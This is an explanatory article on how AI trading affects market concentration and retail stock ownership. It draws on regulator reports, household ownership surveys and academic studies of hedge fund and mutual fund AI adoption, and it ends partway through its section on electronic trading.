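# AI Trading, Market Concentration and Retail Participation

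## What do market concentration and retail participation mean, and who trades with AI?

AI trading is the buying and selling of shares and other financial assets by computer programs that take their signals or decisions from machine-learned models. Financial institutions have used machine learning for about twenty years, according to the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024. Language models have since extended its use to work such as reading company reports. Economists and regulators have asked how AI trading affects market concentration and retail participation. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of an activity. Retail participation is investment by individuals using their own money, as opposed to institutions such as pension funds.

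One fear is that AI will concentrate trading in a few firms. A good trading model needs computing power, data and scarce staff, and much of that cost is the same whether a firm trades a thousand shares a day or a billion, so the firm that trades most pays least per trade. It forecasts prices better, earns more and can spend more on its next model, until smaller rivals give up. The other fear is that retail participation will fall. If AI traders predict prices better, the people on the other side of their trades lose a little more each time. Some people notice this, or come to believe that the market favours machines, and trade less, sell out or never open an account.

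Both fears appear in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an exploratory study by the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator. The AFM considers the concentration of AI trading capacity in a few firms a structural weakness, because large financial institutions and technology-driven trading firms hold most of the computing power and data. Its concern about participation is narrower than the popular one and mainly involves large investors. A self-learning program could detect that a pension fund is partway through a big purchase, buy ahead of it and raise the price the fund pays. Funds that experience this often enough may move their orders to less public venues. Individual investors withdraw only in a dystopian scenario set ten years ahead, which the AFM presents as an extreme case, not a forecast. The AFM also argues that generative AI could bring more individuals into the market by giving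 them analysis that only professionals used to have.

### How a share trade happens

Suppose an individual wants to buy 100 shares in a company. She gives the order to a broker, a firm that trades on its customers' behalf, and the broker sends it to an exchange or another trading venue. Most shares trade on several venues, and brokers increasingly use software to choose among them. The venue matches the order against its order book, the list of prices at which other people and firms are offering to buy or sell. If the highest price anyone will pay is $20.00 and the lowest anyone will accept is $20.04, she pays $20.04 a share. The four-cent gap is called the bid-ask spread.

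The seller on the other side is often a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to both buy and sell. If its next customer sells it 100 shares at $20.00, the market maker has earned $4 and holds as many shares as it did before the two trades. Neither customer had to wait for someone who wanted to make the opposite trade at the same moment, and they paid the spread for that convenience.

A market maker can lose money by trading with someone who knows more than it does, a loss economists call adverse selection. Suppose the buyer is a fund that has correctly worked out that the company's profits will beat expectations, and an hour later the share trades at $20.50. The market maker sold at $20.04, so it has lost 46 cents a share. An ordinary customer brings in about 2 cents a share, measured from the $20.02 midpoint, so it takes 23 ordinary trades to cover the loss from one informed trade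 of the same size. If more than one customer in 24 is informed, the market maker loses money at this spread and has to widen it, which makes trading more expensive for everyone, including people with no special knowledge.

AI can narrow or widen spreads. According to the AFM, better price forecasts help market makers avoid losing money to better-informed traders, so they can quote narrower spreads and keep quoting in turbulent periods. Better forecasts by other traders have the opposite effect because they expose market makers to more informed trading.

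### Algorithmic, high-frequency and AI trading

People often use these terms interchangeably, which causes confusion about how far AI has spread. Algorithmic trading is the broadest term and means that a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders. The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, which reports on the regulator's 2022 investigation, divides such programs into execution algorithms and trading algorithms. An execution algorithm carries out someone else's decision, for instance by splitting a pension fund's large purchase into small orders. A trading algorithm makes the investment decision itself.

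High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that depends on reacting within milliseconds or less and holds positions briefly. It doesn't require AI, since a fast program can follow a simple rule. AI trading is algorithmic trading whose signals or decisions come from machine-learned models. It can be slow. For example, a hedge fund may use a language model to score company announcements and a program to trade on the scores over several months. A market maker that uses a neural network to forecast the next second's price is doing both high-frequency trading and AI trading.

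In an example from the AFM, a program has a single instruction, which is to buy if the price is forecast to be higher one second from now. Experienced traders can supply the forecast with a rule such as "if the price has risen more than 1% in the past ten seconds, expect it to keep rising". Or the firm can fit a logistic regression, a statistical formula that weighs many inputs to produce a probability, on a thousand measurements of recent market activity. The instruction to buy is the same in both cases. The AFM calls a program with a learned forecast and a hand-written instruction "implicitly" based on machine learning. In an "explicitly" machine-learning program, the model also chooses the action, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which orders earn the most.

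Algorithms of some kind have handled most trading in the largest markets for some time. The IMF put their share in 2024 at about 70% of trading in US equities (shares) and more than half of trading in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. These figures cover all algorithmic trading and don't separate out fast trading or trading that used a learned model.

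*Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, an announcement by the Dutch regulator AFM, reports on four large Dutch firms that trade with their own money. At these firms, 80% to 100% of the equity and futures trading algorithms had a machine-learning component. The percentage is a share of algorithms, not of trades, and the AFM warned that its findings do not represent high-frequency trading in general. The firms used machine learning for a fairly limited job. Their models forecast prices from hundreds or thousands of inputs, mostly from the order book, while the actions that followed were hard-coded. None of the firms used reinforcement learning, though most thought it might become promising.

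AI use varies more outside the specialist trading firms. US Senate Homeland Security Committee staff (2024) gathered information from six hedge funds, including Citadel, Renaissance Technologies and Bridgewater, and reported that some funds had used AI to assist trading decisions for years. Ordinary asset managers, which invest clients' money, have been slower to use AI in placing orders. Coalition Greenwich's *AI/ML* (2024) found that only 10% of 90 traders at such firms in the United States and Europe had brought AI or machine learning into equity trading, and 74% had no plans to, even though more than 85% of asset managers already used AI somewhere in research and idea generation. InvestmentNews' *AI is gaining traction with buy-side equity traders* describes another survey by the same research company, of North American traders only, in which 15% used in-house AI to execute trades and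 a further quarter planned to within a year. The surveys covered different groups, so the gap between 10% and 15% is weak evidence of growth. The wording of the question matters even more. McAughtry's *GT Survey* reported that 80% of respondents to a trade magazine's poll used AI "in some capacity".

None of this amounts to AI agents trading on their own, where an agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. In April 2026 the AFM judged that most AI in capital markets was still a component inside other systems and that fully autonomous trading by agents was not widespread. It added that such trading typically still needed approval under rules that people had designed. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported much the same opinion among professional traders that November. They cited the risk of an agent going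 rogue and the value of human relationships, which are reasons not to let even a very capable agent trade alone. Two years earlier, most of the market participants the IMF consulted were uncomfortable with AI that generated and executed trades without human oversight. Exchange-traded funds that let AI build and adjust their portfolios then held less than $1 billion in total, a tiny part of the market.

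### Four kinds of concentration

When somebody predicts that AI will concentrate the market, it is worth asking what exactly is supposed to gather in fewer hands.

Market concentration can mean trading-firm concentration, the share of trading, or of trading profits, that belongs to the few largest trading firms. The IMF observed that where algorithms do much of the trading, a small number of firms also tend to do most of it, and illustrated this with the most active members of Euronext, a European exchange group. It suggested increasing returns to scale as the cause, although the pattern alone doesn't rule out others.

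Ownership concentration is how much of listed companies' shares and votes the few largest asset managers hold. A manager can hold a large share of every listed company and rarely trade, so ownership can become more concentrated while trading becomes less so.

Supplier concentration is how much investors depend on the same few providers of AI models, data and cloud computing. The IMF expects high fixed costs to favour large trading firms, which can build their own systems, and smaller firms to rent from outside companies that may later be hard to leave. If cheap rented AI let a hundred small firms compete, but all of them ran on the same two or three models, it could well lower trading-firm concentration while raising supplier concentration.

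Market concentration can also mean the largest listed companies' share of the market's total value. This measure concerns what investors buy, not who trades. If five companies made up a third of the market's value, a saver in a fund that tracked the whole market would have a third of her investment in those five, even if thousands of firms of similar size traded the shares.

The usual measure for any of these is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, the sum of the squared percentage shares. It runs from near 0, for a market of many small firms, to 10,000, for a single firm with 100%. Take a market in which five firms have 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10%:

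40² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 10² = 1,600 + 625 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 2,650

Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the biggest firm here, with 40% of the market, contributes 1,600 of the 2,650 points, or 60%. A market of five equal-sized firms would score 2,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, in this case about 3.8. If the two smallest firms merged, the index would rise to 2,850.

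Measured concentration depends on whether one counts trading volume or profits. Suppose the same five firms had those shares of trading volume but took 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the profits. The HHI for profits would be 4,150. Looking only at volume would miss much of the concentration, but profits are harder to observe because many trading firms are private.

### Owning shares and trading them

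Retail participation can refer to ownership or trading. Ownership participation is the share of households that own shares, whether directly or through funds and pensions. The retail trading share is the share of trading volume that comes from retail investors' own orders. Someone who sells her individual shares and puts the money into a fund still counts as an owner, but the fund now does the trading. If a few hundred thousand existing shareholders start trading every day, they can raise the retail trading share a good deal without increasing ownership participation. Changes in retail trading therefore don't show whether more or fewer households own shares.

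The best long record of share ownership is the Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has run in a consistent form every three years since 1989. Its latest results are in the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). The Motley Fool's *How Many Americans Own Stock* gives the results up to 2019, Axios' *A record share of U.S. households now own stocks* (2023) gives those for 2022, and Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (2026) gives those for 2025. Direct ownership means holding individual companies' shares outside any fund, managed account or retirement account. Subtracting the direct owners from all owners leaves the families that own shares only through such funds and accounts, though rounding may put this figure out by a percentage point.

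| Year | Families owning any shares | Only through funds or accounts | Families owning shares directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 32% | 15% | 17% |
| 1992 | 37% | 20% | 17% |
| 1995 | 40% | 25% | 15% |
| 1998 | 49% | 30% | 19% |
| 2001 | 53% | 32% | 21% |
| 2004 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| 2007 | 53% | 35% | 18% |
| 2010 | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| 2013 | 49% | 35% | 14% |
| 2016 | 52% | 38% | 14% |
| 2019 | 53% | 38% | 15% |
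| 2022 | 58% | 37% | 21% |
| 2025 | 56% | 37% | 19% |

Overall stock ownership rose by 21 percentage points between 1989 and 2001, while direct ownership rose by only four. Most of the new owners held stock through funds and retirement plans. According to The Motley Fool, membership of 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that American employers offer, grew from 17.3 million in 1989 to 39.8 million in 2000. These savers became shareholders without placing orders on an exchange.

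Ownership then slipped from 53% in 2007 to 49% in 2013. The financial crisis and the growth of fast electronic trading both fall in or around those years, and this series alone is not enough to separate their effects. Total ownership recovered to a record 58% in 2022, helped by a jump in direct ownership from 15% to 21%, the largest change between surveys on record. The Federal Reserve considers part of that jump temporary, according to Beren. Both measures were two points lower in 2025, but total ownership was still higher than in any survey before 2022.

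These percentages count families, not money. Among families with direct holdings in 2025, the median holding was $30,000 and the mean was $524,300, because a small number of very large portfolios pull up the average. Ownership also differs by race and ethnicity. The Pew Research Center reports from the same survey that in 2022, 66% of White families owned shares in some form, compared with 39% of Black families and 28% of Hispanic families. Shares can make up more of household wealth even as fewer families own them, because rising prices can increase their value without new investors. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that shares made up a record 33% of US household wealth at the end of 2025, the same year in which the Federal Reserve found fewer families owning any.

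Gallup has asked American adults since 1998 whether they own stock, including through funds and retirement savings. Most of its readings before 2008 were 60% or higher, and the lowest were 52% in 2013 and 2016, according to Gallup's *U.S. Stock Ownership Highest Since 2008*. Ownership was 62% in both 2024 and 2025, according to Gallup's *What Percentage of Americans Own Stock?* (2025). In April 2026 it was 58%, which The Motley Fool describes as the first meaningful decline since 2016, but the four-point fall could be chance. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 adults, with a margin of error of four points, and the margin on the difference between two polls of that size is nearly six points. The fall is, however, in the same direction as the change in the Federal Reserve's much larger survey.

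## Does AI give the largest investment firms an advantage?

People fear that AI will concentrate trading in a few firms mainly because a good model costs the same however much money a firm invests with it, while the income from the model grows with the amount invested. A forecast that adds one percentage point to annual returns earns an extra $500,000 a year for a firm that invests $50 million and $500 million for one that invests $50 billion.

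### Fixed costs and break-even size

Suppose an AI system costs $10 million a year and adds one percentage point to a firm's annual return. The firm needs more than $1 billion in assets for the system to pay for itself, because 1% of $1 billion is $10 million. If the system cost $100,000 a year, the firm would need more than $10 million.

If rivals adopt similar systems, they will buy the same underpriced shares and push up the price before the firm has bought all it wants. If this cuts the gain from one percentage point to half a point, the break-even size doubles, to $2 billion for the expensive system and $20 million for the cheap one. The table shows what four firms would gain or lose each year after paying for the system.

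| Firm's assets | $10 million system, 1 point | $10 million system, half a point | $100,000 system, 1 point | $100,000 system, half a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | −$9.5 million | −$9.75 million | +$0.4 million | +$0.15 million |
| $500 million | −$5 million | −$7.5 million | +$4.9 million | +$2.4 million |
| $1.5 billion | +$5 million | −$2.5 million | +$14.9 million | +$7.4 million |
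| $10 billion | +$90 million | +$40 million | +$99.9 million | +$49.9 million |

With the expensive system, rivals' adoption costs the largest firm $50 million a year but leaves it well ahead, while the $1.5 billion firm would do better to give the system up. Competition can therefore reduce both the gains from AI and the number of firms that find it worth buying. All four firms keep using the cheap system, and the $500 million firm gains almost as much per dollar from it as the $10 billion firm.

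The example leaves out that clients receive most of any extra return, so a firm that pays for the system out of its fees needs even more assets to break even. It also leaves out that a large firm's own trades move prices against it. Suppose the gain starts at one percentage point and shrinks by a tenth of a point for every billion dollars the firm invests on the forecast. A firm that invests $1 billion earns an extra 0.9%, or $9 million. With $5 billion it earns 0.5%, or $25 million, and with $8 billion only 0.2%, or $16 million. A bigger firm can stop at $5 billion and invest the rest some other way, so it can earn as much from the forecast as a $5 billion firm, but no more.

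How much size matters depends on what a useful AI system costs. The IMF found that the price of a given amount of computing had dropped dramatically, but leading models had become so much more complex that the total cost of training one had risen. An investment firm can avoid that cost by renting a finished model, though this doesn't give it the private records of trades and clients that, in the IMF's view, let some financial firms train better models than others. Size can also be a disadvantage. The IMF noted that some of the larger banks have old computer systems and may face stricter requirements to explain their models. It expects AI to help non-bank firms such as hedge funds, especially the largest, grow in importance.

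Skilled staff are the other large cost. Abis and Veldkamp (2021), in *The Changing Economics of Knowledge Production*, modelled an investment firm as a kind of factory. Data managers clean and organise raw data, and analysts use the result to produce knowledge, which here means forecasts good enough to trade on. In symbols:

K = A × D^α × L^(1−α)

The model gives a firm's knowledge as K = A·D^α·L^(1−α), where D is organised data, L is analysts' labour, A is the firm's productivity, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much data counts relative to labour. Because the two exponents add up to one, a firm with twice the data and twice the analysts produces exactly twice the knowledge, so size brings no advantage at this stage. A larger firm can gain an advantage afterwards by applying the same forecast to more money, but the model does not cover that step.

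Abis and Veldkamp used job adverts and wages at investment firms to estimate that α, which measures how much production relies on data rather than labour, is about 0.05 higher for machine learning than for older methods. They predicted that workers' share of income would therefore fall by 5%, with the difference going to the owners of data. This favours firms that already have a lot of data, provided they can also hire people who know how to use it. By the end of 2018, about one in seven financial analysts at the investment firms they studied had AI or big-data skills.

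### Hedge funds that use generative AI

Generative AI looks like the cheap system in the example, since anyone can subscribe to ChatGPT. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it has helped hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy people. Funds don't have to disclose whether they use AI, so the paper infers their use from the trades of 644 hedge fund companies between 2016 and 2024.

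American rules require large investment managers to report their shareholdings every quarter. The researchers gave ChatGPT transcripts of companies' earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts, and asked it 14 questions about each company, such as how it expected its revenue to change over the next quarter. The answers became scores between −1 and 1. For each fund company and quarter, the researchers then ran two regressions, which estimate how well a set of factors explains an outcome, in this case the percentage change in each of the fund's shareholdings. The first used five ordinary facts about the companies, including their size, recent return and analysts' recommendations. The second added the 14 ChatGPT scores.

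A fund's "GenAI Reliance" is the difference between the two regressions' R², the fraction of the variation that each explains. If the ordinary facts explain 15% of the variation in a fund's trading and adding the scores raises this to 40%, its reliance is 0.25.

Some funds will match ChatGPT's scores by luck, so the researchers counted adopters with an F-test, which checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would normally produce. About 3% of fund companies passed in the years before 2022, when hardly any could have been using such tools. At the end of 2022, 23% passed, and after subtracting two points for false positives the researchers estimated that 21% of hedge funds had adopted generative AI. Their estimate rose to over 40% in 2023 and close to 60% in 2024. They also surveyed 33 of the fund companies and found adoption of 21% by the end of 2022, 33% by 2023 and 63% by 2024,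 a good match for such a small survey. Pai (2025), in *Hedge funds accelerate Gen AI adoption as investor scrutiny rises, AIMA finds*, reports an industry association's finding that 95% of fund managers used generative AI. That figure covers any use at work, while Sheng and colleagues measured use in choosing investments.

To estimate the effect on performance, they compared the link between reliance and returns before and after the third quarter of 2022. They detected no link before then. Afterwards, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of reliance was associated with an abnormal return (the part not explained by the risks taken) that was 2% to 4% a year higher. This is the gap between heavy and light reliance, although people often repeat it as the gap between users and non-users. The researchers calculated what each fund would have earned by holding its reported shares for the next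 quarter. These returns differ from what the funds' clients received because they leave out bets on falling prices, trades within the quarter and fees.

Large, old and active fund companies gained from reliance on AI, while small, young and less active ones didn't gain significantly. Even the small companies in the sample were big enough to have to report their holdings, so the result may not apply to a fund with a few million dollars. The gains were also much larger at companies that had advertised AI jobs before ChatGPT's release. At those companies, a one-standard-deviation increase in reliance was associated with a quarterly return 1.32 percentage points higher, compared with 0.25 points at the others. In the survey, over 70% of funds found it at least moderately challenging to fit the tools into their work, and a similar share said the same about having the expertise in-house. A subscription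 may cost $100,000 or far less, but paying the staff who make it useful can bring the total closer to the $10 million case.

Investment companies that didn't run hedge funds also increased their use of generative AI, but with little benefit. Their unadjusted returns fell as their reliance on it rose, and only one risk-adjusted measure gave weak evidence of a gain. Sheng and colleagues suggest this is because mutual funds and similar managers have narrower mandates, face more scrutiny from regulators and have less of the data and expertise needed to benefit from the tools.

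The strength of this evidence depends on the reliance measure. Goyal (2025), in his conference discussion of *Generative AI and Asset Management*, believed the central result but raised several doubts. Adding variables to a regression can't lower its R² and nearly always raises it, so every fund appears to rely on ChatGPT to some degree, even in years before ChatGPT existed. If ChatGPT's scores were pure noise, adding 14 of them would still raise the R² by about 0.24 on average (14 divided by 59) for a fund with 60 reported holdings, and by about 0.03 for a fund with 500. The average reliance in the sample is 0.26, so a good part of the measure may reflect how few holdings a fund has. If funds with few holdings did better after 2022 for some other reason, their better performance would look like an effect of ChatGPT. The F-test does allow for the number of holdings. Sheng and colleagues used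 it to help define early adopters and found similar results when they compared those funds with others, which removes some of the doubt.

Goyal also objected that the measure ignores direction, so a fund that regularly did the opposite of what ChatGPT's scores suggested would count as reliant. The published August 2025 draft compares individual trades and finds that those that agreed with the AI earned 2.57% a quarter, while those that disagreed earned 0.35%. But the researchers worked out what the AI recommended from the same regressions, so if a fund tended to sell after good scores, a sale after a good score would count as agreement.

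Goyal's last puzzle concerns the years before 2022. ChatGPT predicts past returns quite well from old information, and hedge funds were presumably good at picking shares too, so their trades in those years should have matched its scores to some extent, but they hardly did. He concluded that either ChatGPT or the hedge funds must have been worse at predicting returns then than he had assumed. The puzzle remains, but the sudden rise in 2022, which the survey also shows, is hard to explain unless funds changed how they traded.

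### Mutual funds

Two studies of mutual funds, which pool the savings of many investors, contradict the finding that other managers gain nothing. *Do Mutual Funds Benefit from the Adoption of AI Technology?* (Zhang, 2024) used job adverts to estimate the share of AI staff at the companies that run American funds. Between 2017 and 2022, the fifth of funds with the highest share returned 2.89% a year more than the fifth with the lowest.

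Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2026), in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, trained a neural network to predict share returns from company accounts, filings, earnings calls and 697 million news articles. They then measured how far each fund's holdings leaned towards the shares the network ranked highly. Over the two decades to 2022, the tenth of funds that leaned furthest towards its predictions beat the tenth that leaned furthest away by 2.4% to 3.0% a year after adjusting for risk.

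A fund can lean towards the shares a model favours without using a model, because a good human stock-picker would often choose the same ones. Only 46 funds in the study described themselves as AI funds, though these scored far higher than similar funds. The gap is also partly due to the funds at the bottom, which had bet against the network's predictions with more than a third of their portfolios. An average fund that adopted AI should therefore expect less than 2.4%.

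Hu and colleagues found that smaller funds, and funds from smaller groups, followed the machine-learning signals better, the opposite of Sheng and colleagues' finding on size. They attribute this to small funds' trades moving prices less, as in the shrinking-gain example above. Both results could be right. Machine-learning signals often point to shares that are expensive to trade in quantity, which limits large funds. Getting useful answers out of earnings calls may depend more on staff, which large hedge funds can afford. If so, AI would give large firms an advantage in some strategies and a disadvantage in others.

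### An early lead that faded

Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) found in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* that the hedge funds that adopted AI first are no longer ahead, which suggests that AI does not give firms a lasting advantage. They classified 7,896 American hedge funds, counting a fund as AI-driven only if its strategy description mentioned using AI to predict prices and generate trading signals.

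Before 2017, AI-driven hedge funds beat other hedge funds by about 50 basis points (half a percentage point) a month, or roughly 6% a year, according to a summary of the NBER paper *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). After that, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The monthly lead shrank by about 6 basis points each year, and early adopters lost theirs too. The original lead seems to have come from the AI strategies themselves, since AI-driven funds beat other funds run by the same firm by about 35 basis points a month.

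AI-driven funds held only about $12 billion in 2024, a little over 1% of the hedge fund assets in the database. This is far smaller than the adoption estimates from Sheng and colleagues because the measure is narrower. A fund that uses machine learning for part of its research but doesn't mention it in its strategy description goes into the comparison group. If more funds in that group were using AI after 2017, the AI-driven funds' lead would have faded even if AI were still raising returns.

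Another possible cause is crowding, where too many funds trade on the same signals. The 2025 version of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* reported that AI funds' returns moved together more than those of other funds. The 2026 version reports that they move together less, with an average correlation between pairs of funds of 0.021, against 0.124 for non-AI funds. The newer figures count against crowding among AI funds, but they deserve limited weight because the result reversed between drafts.

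The hedge funds that use ChatGPT may also lose their lead over time. The data from Sheng and colleagues end in September 2024, about two years after these funds began to gain, and the earlier machine-learning lead lasted longer than that. They already found one sign of erosion. In 2022, bid-ask spreads were wider on shares held by AI-reliant hedge funds, as one would expect if market makers were protecting themselves from better-informed traders. By 2024, when most hedge funds were using the tools, this effect had disappeared.

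### Why an upgrade loses value as rivals adopt it

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) offers a theory of why this happens. In the model, every investor can see the same public record of past prices, company payouts and economic statistics. Each also has a private clue, for instance that a supplier has unexpectedly strong orders. Better AI finds more patterns in the public record but doesn't give an investor any secret data.

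Imagine that one investor upgrades while nobody else does. Her model finds a pattern in old company reports that suggests a share is too cheap. She buys, and she profits because the price doesn't yet reflect the pattern. Now suppose many others have upgraded. They find the same pattern and buy, and the price rises before she has done any analysis. An investor with a simple model can see the higher price and infer that somebody has good reason to buy. The upgrade is now worth only what it adds to the information already in the price. In the version of the model with an exact formula:

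value of the upgrade = (1/γ) × (what the extra analysis reveals about the payoff, beyond the price, the private clue and simpler analysis)

Here γ measures how cautious the investor is about risk. The second bracket gets smaller as AI spreads. In Shimao's worked example, the upgrade's value falls from 0.0233 to 0.0102. In Shimao's experiment, where neural networks learned to forecast from market data and traded on their forecasts, it fell from 0.0213 to 0.0119, or 44%. The units are arbitrary, so only the proportions matter.

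Scale still matters in the formula. An investor who is half as cautious gets twice the value from the same analysis, and a large firm can usually bear more risk than a small one. If adoption by rivals shrinks the gain by the same proportion for everyone, the large firm still gains more in dollars. In the fixed-cost example, a 44% fall in the gain would raise the break-even size for the $10 million system from $1 billion to about $1.8 billion. But a firm below that size would also lose less by going without the system, because it could learn part of what the analysis shows from the price.

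As AI spreads, prices become more useful to some people and less useful to others. In the neural experiment, seeing the current price improved an observer's dividend forecasts. As AI spread, that improvement grew by 12.4% for an observer with a simple model and shrank by 6.8% for one with an advanced model, because she could already work out much of what the price reflected.

The advanced observer loses because prices come to contain less of investors' private information. An investor trades on a private clue in proportion to β/(γ × v), where β is how much the clue changes her forecast and v is the uncertainty that remains. Better public analysis lowers β because the clue adds less to what she already knows, so she trades less on it. It also lowers v, which makes her trade more on it. Shimao proves that, under the model's assumptions, the fall in β has the larger effect when AI is first deployed.

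This example uses invented numbers to show how the two effects combine. Suppose γ is 1, an investor's uncertainty about a company's condition has a variance of 4, the error in her private clue also has a variance of 4, and the share's payoff has a further variance of 1 that nobody can forecast. She gives the clue a weight of 4/(4+4) = 0.5. Her remaining uncertainty is 2 about the company plus 1 that is unforecastable, so she trades 0.5/3, or about 0.17 units, for each unit of the clue. If better AI cuts her starting uncertainty from 4 to 1, the clue's weight falls to 1/(1+4) = 0.2 and her remaining uncertainty to 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, so she trades 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11 units. She trades a third less on her private clue even though she is better informed. Without the unforecastable part, the two effects would cancel out exactly.

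When everyone behaves like this, people can learn less about others' private information from prices. In one of Shimao's numerical examples, the precision with which prices reveal new private information falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI arrives, then to 2.07 after investors retrain their models on the new prices. Investors who never bought the advanced AI contribute to the second fall, because they too are learning from prices that other people's AI has changed.

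A simulation like this can show that the argument is consistent and that the effects still appear when trained networks replace algebra, but it can't show how large they are on a real exchange. The neural results are averages of three training runs, and the networks' coefficients kept drifting when they trained on fresh data, so the 44% describes a market that had not settled after six rounds of retraining. The model also assumes a competitive market, in which no investor is big enough to move the price alone. It therefore leaves out the trading costs that hold large firms back, and it also leaves out the cost of hiring staff.

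Shimao also tested parts of the mechanism outside the simulated market. Across 58,807 quarterly earnings results of American companies, adding share prices and other current market data cut the error of a simple forecasting model by 0.60% and that of a richer model by 0.14%. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, also forecast earnings for 50 cases from the same financial information. Shimao then changed only a hypothetical private estimate and measured how far each forecast moved. When both models also had past market returns, the newer one's forecasts moved about 6% less than the older one's. Both results fit the theory, but they concern forecasts, while the theory's claim that the value of an upgrade falls concerns profits.

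### Have hedge fund assets become more concentrated?

If AI has given large firms an advantage, it should eventually raise their share of the industry's money. The latest figures show growth in these firms' assets more clearly than growth in their share. *Billion Dollar Club*, a survey by the data company With Intelligence of hedge fund firms with at least $1 billion, puts their combined assets at a record $4 trillion. Part of any such record comes from firms passing the $1 billion threshold. A firm with $950 million enters the survey after a 6% return, even if its share of the industry hasn't changed. Calculating these firms' share requires an industry total measured in the same way. *Private Funds Statistics* (2025), from the US regulator, the SEC, gives a total above $10 trillion for the third quarter of 2023, but it counts gross assets, which include those that funds bought with borrowed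 money.

Investment returns have recently mattered much more than new money in deciding which funds grow. Funds that buy some shares and bet against others held $1.76 trillion at the end of June 2026, according to HFR's *Hedge Fund Industry Asset Growth Shatters Records* (2026). That was $173 billion more than three months earlier, and only $9.8 billion of the increase was net new investment from clients. Returns differ widely between funds. HFR's *Hedge Fund Launches Highest in Four Years as Investors Position for Volatility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the best-performing tenth of funds in its main index gained 47.3% on average and the worst tenth lost 11.3%. Two funds that started the year with equal assets and earned those returns would end it with 62% and 38% of their combined assets.

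Gaps that wide could concentrate the industry quickly if the same large firms kept outperforming. New funds are opening at the fastest rate in four years, though 72 funds closed in the last quarter of 2025. HFR's figures don't separate large funds from small ones or AI users from the rest, so it is unclear whether the largest firms' share has risen. Funds that describe themselves as AI-driven manage too little money to have changed that share much on their own. Any effect of AI would have to come through the much larger group of firms that use it without building their strategy around it.

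## Did electronic trading leave trading to fewer firms?

The move from floor dealers to computers is the closest precedent for AI trading. It too rewarded firms that could spend heavily on technology, and its results have been visible for more than twenty years. Trading became much cheaper for most investors, while a small group of firms earned a large share of the profits. Costs might have fallen further if more firms had competed, though some of the profits may come from activities that cost ordinary investors little. Floor trading was also concentrated, so electronic trading did not replace a market of many small dealers.

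### One specialist for each company's shares

For most of the twentieth century, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) assigned each listed company's shares to a single specialist, a dealer who stood at a fixed post on the trading floor. Brokers brought their customers' orders to the post. The specialist kept the order book, matched buyers with sellers when he could, and traded with his firm's own money when he couldn't. In return, the exchange required him to keep trading orderly, for example by buying when the price was falling and nobody else would.

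A specialist knew more about the waiting orders than anyone else on the floor and could profit from this at customers' expense. In 2004, five specialist firms paid about $242 million to settle charges that they had traded ahead of customers' orders, or had stepped between a buyer and a seller who could have dealt with each other directly. By then, after years of mergers, only seven specialist firms served the exchange.

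An HHI of 10,000 for each share would overstate the specialist's dominance, because customers could leave orders at prices they chose and many trades matched one customer with another. But an investor who wanted to trade immediately usually depended on one dealer if no other customer wanted the opposite trade.

Exchange rules also kept trading expensive. Until 1997, the smallest price step for most American shares was an eighth of a dollar, so the bid-ask spread was at least 12.5 cents. Someone who bought 100 shares at that spread and immediately sold them lost $12.50. The exchanges moved to sixteenths of a dollar in 1997 and to cents in 2001, which cut the minimum loss to $1. Part of the fall in trading costs therefore came from the rule changes and would have happened even if people had kept doing the dealing.

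### Open order books

Any firm connected to an electronic order book can post prices without an exchange appointing it as the dealer. New electronic venues began to compete for trading in NYSE-listed shares, and from 2007 the SEC's rules generally stopped one venue from filling an order at a worse price than another venue was displaying. The SEC's 2010 *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* reports that the NYSE's share of trading in its own listed shares fell from 79.1% in January 2005 to 25.1% in October 2009, while the average time to fill a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7. In 2008 the NYSE replaced its specialists with "designated market makers", who must keep quoting but no longer see incoming orders before everyone else.

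Trading thus spread across more venues, but not necessarily across more trading firms. The same few firms can connect to every venue, and a firm that can afford every connection has an advantage over one that can afford only some.

The best evidence that computers themselves lowered trading costs comes from 2003, when the NYSE began to publish its best prices automatically instead of having staff update them by hand. It made the change for a few shares in January and for all of them by the end of May. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) compared shares that had already switched with shares that had not. Algorithmic trading increased after the switch, and spreads on large companies' shares narrowed, mainly because market makers lost less to better-informed traders. The study found no clear benefit for smaller companies' shares. Market makers'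 earnings per trade also rose for a while, which the researchers thought might reflect the temporary advantage of the first firms with good programs.

Other studies mostly agree about trading costs in normal conditions. The IMF concluded from the research that algorithmic trading generally makes it easier to trade and helps prices reflect information, though it can increase short-term volatility. In the market for US government bonds, the move to electronic trading improved trading conditions overall but may have led to rare episodes in which it became extremely hard to trade.

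Market makers can earn more even as trading gets cheaper, if volume grows enough. For example, a firm that earns two cents a share on 10 million shares a day takes in $200,000. If competition cuts its earnings to half a cent a share but its daily volume grows to 100 million shares, it takes in $500,000.

### Why the fastest firms keep winning

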